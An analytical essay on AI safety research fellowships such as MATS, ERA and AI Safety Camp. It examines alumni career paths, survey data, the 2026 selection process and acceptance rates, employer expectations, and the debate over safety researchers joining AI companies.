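During a summer research project, Christopher Clay tried to trace how people moved between programs by compiling 647 profiles of alumni and current participants from nine fellowships that could lead directly to a job. The fellowships included MATS, the fellowship at GovAI (a governance research organization) and ERA, a British research fellowship. Clay used AI tools to extract the data, then judged by eye, without a formal definition, whether each person worked in AI safety. Clay warned that the career results were only a rough guide. Counting which programs people attended takes less judgment, though profiles may omit some.

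Of the 218 people from MATS, 33 (15.1%) had done another fellowship first and 15 (6.9%) did one afterwards. ERA had the opposite pattern, with 8 of its 84 people arriving from another fellowship and 17 going on to one. So MATS is more often the last program someone attends. The count of later fellowships is probably too low, because current participants haven't had a chance to do another. But 173 of the 218 MATS participants had done no other fellowship, so only a minority moved from one program to another.

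Nine people in Clay's data took part in both MATS and AI Safety Camp. Another 13 did both MATS and SPAR, a part-time mentoring program, and seven did both MATS and ARENA, a course in machine learning engineering. Clay counted moves in both directions, so some of the nine may have gone to the camp after MATS. Even if all nine went to the camp first, they make up only 4% of the MATS alumni in the data. The data covers about half of all MATS alumni, so the real number is probably higher, but very few of the camp's more than 500 participants can have gone on to MATS.

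Across the nine fellowships, 11.1% of people did another afterwards, which Clay thought inefficient. A commenter disagreed, arguing that some people might need one fellowship to change careers and others two. MATS's extension supports the commenter's view, since most participants evidently have a use for more than three months.

### The 2025 alumni survey

MATS surveyed its alumni again in the third quarter of 2025 and got 123 answers. The results are in an analysis of the program's selection process that MATS (2026) generated on 10 May. The analysis has no named author and is on a separate website, but it almost certainly comes from inside MATS because it uses internal application records and mentor ratings and advises on the next cohort.

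The survey's figures on where alumni work can't be right. Respondents answered yes or no to working in AI safety organizations, leading AI companies, government and academia, but the analysts didn't explain the boundaries between these categories. The percentages in their table of 106 respondents work out to 101 people at AI safety organizations and 86 at leading AI companies, so at least 81 people would have to be in both groups.

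A safety team at Anthropic might reasonably count as both, but 86 is 81% of the respondents, and MATS had counted only a little over 200 of its 450 alumni at companies, government institutes and nonprofits combined. The table also puts all 18 respondents from the latest group at leading AI companies. The accompanying text gives 50–80% or more for AI safety organizations, while the lowest figure in the table is 83%. The most likely explanation is a mistake in processing the answers, so I would not use these columns.

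The funding column is at least plausible. Among respondents, 33 of 43 from the fourth to sixth cohorts said they had received funding after MATS, compared with 16 of 63 from the seventh and eighth. The later groups had much less time to apply, and the analysts counted a missing answer as a no. The funding could have paid for independent research or for starting an organization, so the column suggests at most that many alumni lived on a grant at some point.

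When describing how MATS had helped them, 32 respondents mentioned better research or technical skills, 30 a stronger résumé, 24 professional connections and 21 a reference from their mentor. The analysts concluded that skills mattered less than connections and credentials, although skills were the most common single answer. Their conclusion is reasonable if the other three answers are added together, because all three make a person easier to hire. MATS advises treating the survey as an upper bound on its impact, since successful alumni are more likely to respond.

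### Some individual careers

Marius Hobbhahn did independent alignment research before joining the winter 2022–23 SERI MATS cohort under Evan Hubinger, and also attended AI Safety Camp. Hobbhahn was independent only briefly before becoming chief executive of Apollo Research, which now hires other people.

Two people also joined MATS's own staff. Skylar spent seven years as a data analyst for the Seattle Mariners, a baseball team, and changed careers in 2025 after courses from BlueDot Impact and a project at AI Safety Camp. Chris, a former Google researcher with a doctorate in neuroscience, worked independently on AI safety before joining. Both are now research managers who help participants with their projects, providing some of the support that people working alone lacked.

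Some people, such as jacquesthibs after MATS and Lucius Bushnaq's team after AI Safety Camp, also received grants to continue after a program. At least four of Refine's five participants went on to found, join or help run an organization. People who stay independent don't appear on staff pages, so public examples probably make leaving independent work look more common than it is.

### Getting into MATS in 2026

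MATS had about 100 mentors for summer 2026 and planned to run three programs a year instead of two. Its autumn 2026 program added tracks for biosecurity and for people who want to found organizations.

Getting in has become much harder. *The bar at MATS has raised every program for 4 years now* gives an acceptance rate of 33% for summer 2022 and 4.3% for summer 2025, or about 7% of those who finished every stage of the application. The figures for summer 2026 come from MATS's *B1 — How many applicants made it to each stage?*

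| Stage | People | Share of applicants |
|---|---|---|
| Applied | 2,203 | 100% |
| Passed the first screen | 1,991 | 90.4% |
| Reached the mentors' review | 804 | 36.5% |
| Ranked by at least one mentor or team | 189 | 8.6% |
| Received an offer | 126 | 5.7% |

For summer 2026, MATS reviewed all applicants centrally before passing the strongest to mentors. A language model screened out people who clearly fell short, then graded the rest against written criteria. For experimental research, research skills made up 50% of the score, technical skills 35% and soft skills 15%. MATS left the research score unchanged if the person's experience closely matched the work they had applied for, but multiplied it by 0.85 if their experience was adjacent and by 0.6 if it was distant.

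Suppose two applicants earn eight out of ten on everything, but one comes from a distant field. The first keeps a score of 8, and the other gets

0.5 × (8 × 0.6) + 0.35 × 8 + 0.15 × 8 = 6.4

That makes sense if the aim is to find people who can contribute to a mentor's project within weeks. It would count against linguists or sociologists, whom Adam Shimi had hoped to recruit for Refine.

Mentors still made the final choice. MATS's *Part A — Did the 10.0 selection pipeline work?* compares their rankings with the central scores. Among people who reached the mentors' review, someone ranked by a mentor had a higher score than someone ranked by none about 68% of the time, compared with 50% by chance. In earlier cohorts, application information explained only 8% to 34% of the variation in mentors' later ratings of participants. A standard coding test helped predict who got in but had almost no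 relation to those ratings. A rejection from MATS is therefore weak evidence that someone can't do research.

MATS's *B8 — Do returning applicants do better than first-timers?* counts 569 repeat applicants in 2026, about a quarter of the total. Applicants with a reference from an AI safety organization did better than those with other kinds of reference, but people working alone have trouble getting one. In an older comment, Kidd wrote that many people MATS rejected were already proficient and had no better option than MATS, because independent research was worse for them. He described the usual alternative as applying for funding, moving to a research hub and hoping that a mentor answered their emails.

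### What employers wanted

When MATS interviewed employers in late 2025, it also asked how programs could better prepare people for jobs. John Teichman conducted all the interviews, fewer of them on governance than on technical work, and MATS describes the result as a synthesis of impressions.

Because supervisors were scarce, even employers with money to hire looked for people who needed very little supervision. Kidd described the same problem at the companies, and believed one person on Anthropic's alignment team had 18 people reporting to them. Some large organizations could have supervised more people, but internal headcount limits stopped them from hiring.

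Employers trusted direct experience of working with someone, or a recommendation from a colleague they respected, more than interviews, credentials or even publications. Someone who has worked alone for two years may therefore have good papers but lack the evidence employers trust most. A MATS mentor can provide a reference, but some employers found that three-month projects were too short to distinguish a researcher who could work independently from one who did well under close supervision. These employers wanted longer evaluations, while others proposed four-week trials, which would let them screen four or five times as many people but leave less time for research.

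Employers also asked for standardized mentor evaluations covering qualities such as research taste (the ability to pick promising questions), speed, communication and independence. These would take little effort, and AI Safety Camp could provide them too, though a reference from a little-known research lead would carry less weight.

The field grows by about 25% a year, according to an estimate Kidd cited, while applications to MATS grow by 40–70%. If both trends continue, more trained people will compete for each job, and some will remain independent because nobody has hired them. A survey that measures success by who is "still in the field" would count them as successes.

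### What beginners can contribute as AI improves

Some teams at leading AI companies told MATS that AI had "completely changed" how they worked in three years. Experienced engineers could spot and fix badly designed AI-generated code, but junior engineers often accepted it, and somebody later had to rewrite it. In late 2025, organizations expected that within two to five years they would need fewer juniors to carry out technical work and more people who could choose good questions, use judgment and direct AI systems.

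Employers still preferred Iterators, the strong experimenters whom MATS mostly places. But most of the technical organizations expected Connectors, who create new research directions, to become more valuable within two years as AI took over day-to-day experiments. Refine had tried to produce Connectors in 2022, when AI could help much less with the rest of the work. Kidd also expected management skills to become scarcer, but warned strong Iterators against giving up what they do well to look for a new paradigm.

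Kidd thinks beginners have one advantage because they have often spent more time with the newest tools than people with established jobs. But a commenter on *The case for AI safety capacity-building work*, a 2026 post about training and recruiting people for the field, expected AI to outperform top experts around 2028 and would already give less priority to the earliest stages of training. Someone replied that very little of people's impact in AI safety comes from their research, and that newcomers could use AI models to fill gaps in their experience. If the reply is right, years of training matter less than they used to, but a newcomer working alone still needs someone to point out when a convincing result is wrong.

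### Joining an AI company

Clay estimated that about 30 people, or 4.5% of those in the nine fellowships, worked at leading AI companies but were not explicitly on safety teams. The estimate therefore does not show how many joined these companies in total. It also does not show how many of the 30 were making AI more capable, since some may have worked in policy, security or other roles.

In the 2024 survey, the ratio of MATS alumni in safety roles to those in capabilities roles was about 56 to one, or roughly 19 to one with late answers included. Someone writing for MATS in a forum discussion later put it at eight to one. The ratio may be lower because the newer data follow careers over time and could include people who ignore surveys, or because alumni have had longer to change jobs. In either case, the 2024 result no longer looks like the best estimate.

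How to put safety research into practice can only be studied properly inside a company. Employers told MATS that people in these jobs have to reduce harmful outputs without making a model worse at coding, following instructions or getting facts right. Companies tend to fill the jobs with engineers they already employ. Access to the newest models matters less for research. Kidd thought outsiders could do excellent interpretability work on openly available models, but that studying how a weaker model can supervise a stronger one needs more capable models.

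Defenders of programs like MATS also argue that far fewer people work on safety than on capabilities, so each additional safety researcher matters more. One gave a hypothetical example in which 10,000 people work on capabilities and 1,000 on safety. A program that sent 500 people to each side would change the ratio from 10:1 to 7:1. This argument assumes that the ratio is what matters and that safety work does not speed up AI. Kidd rejects the second assumption because he considers all safety work to be capabilities work to some extent. He cites training models on human feedback, which researchers developed partly for safety and which made the models much more useful to customers.

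Critics worry about how companies influence the people who join them. One commenter judged training programs by whether they mostly send people to places with incentives to build more powerful AI, or to positions where their main incentive is to help others understand the situation accurately. An independent researcher can criticize a company's plans or drop a project for a better one without an employer's permission. But a researcher living from grant to grant depends on funders, who also prefer some kinds of work to others.

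When people join large safety organizations, smaller organizations can lose out as much as independent research does. *The case for AI safety capacity-building work*, by a Coefficient Giving staff member, argues that many of the people now being hired by larger safety organizations, including Anthropic's safety teams, would have more impact by founding or joining organizations that train and support others. Those people are also the most likely future supervisors. They can still mentor newcomers after joining a company, as many MATS mentors at Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI do, but they have to fit it around a full-time job.
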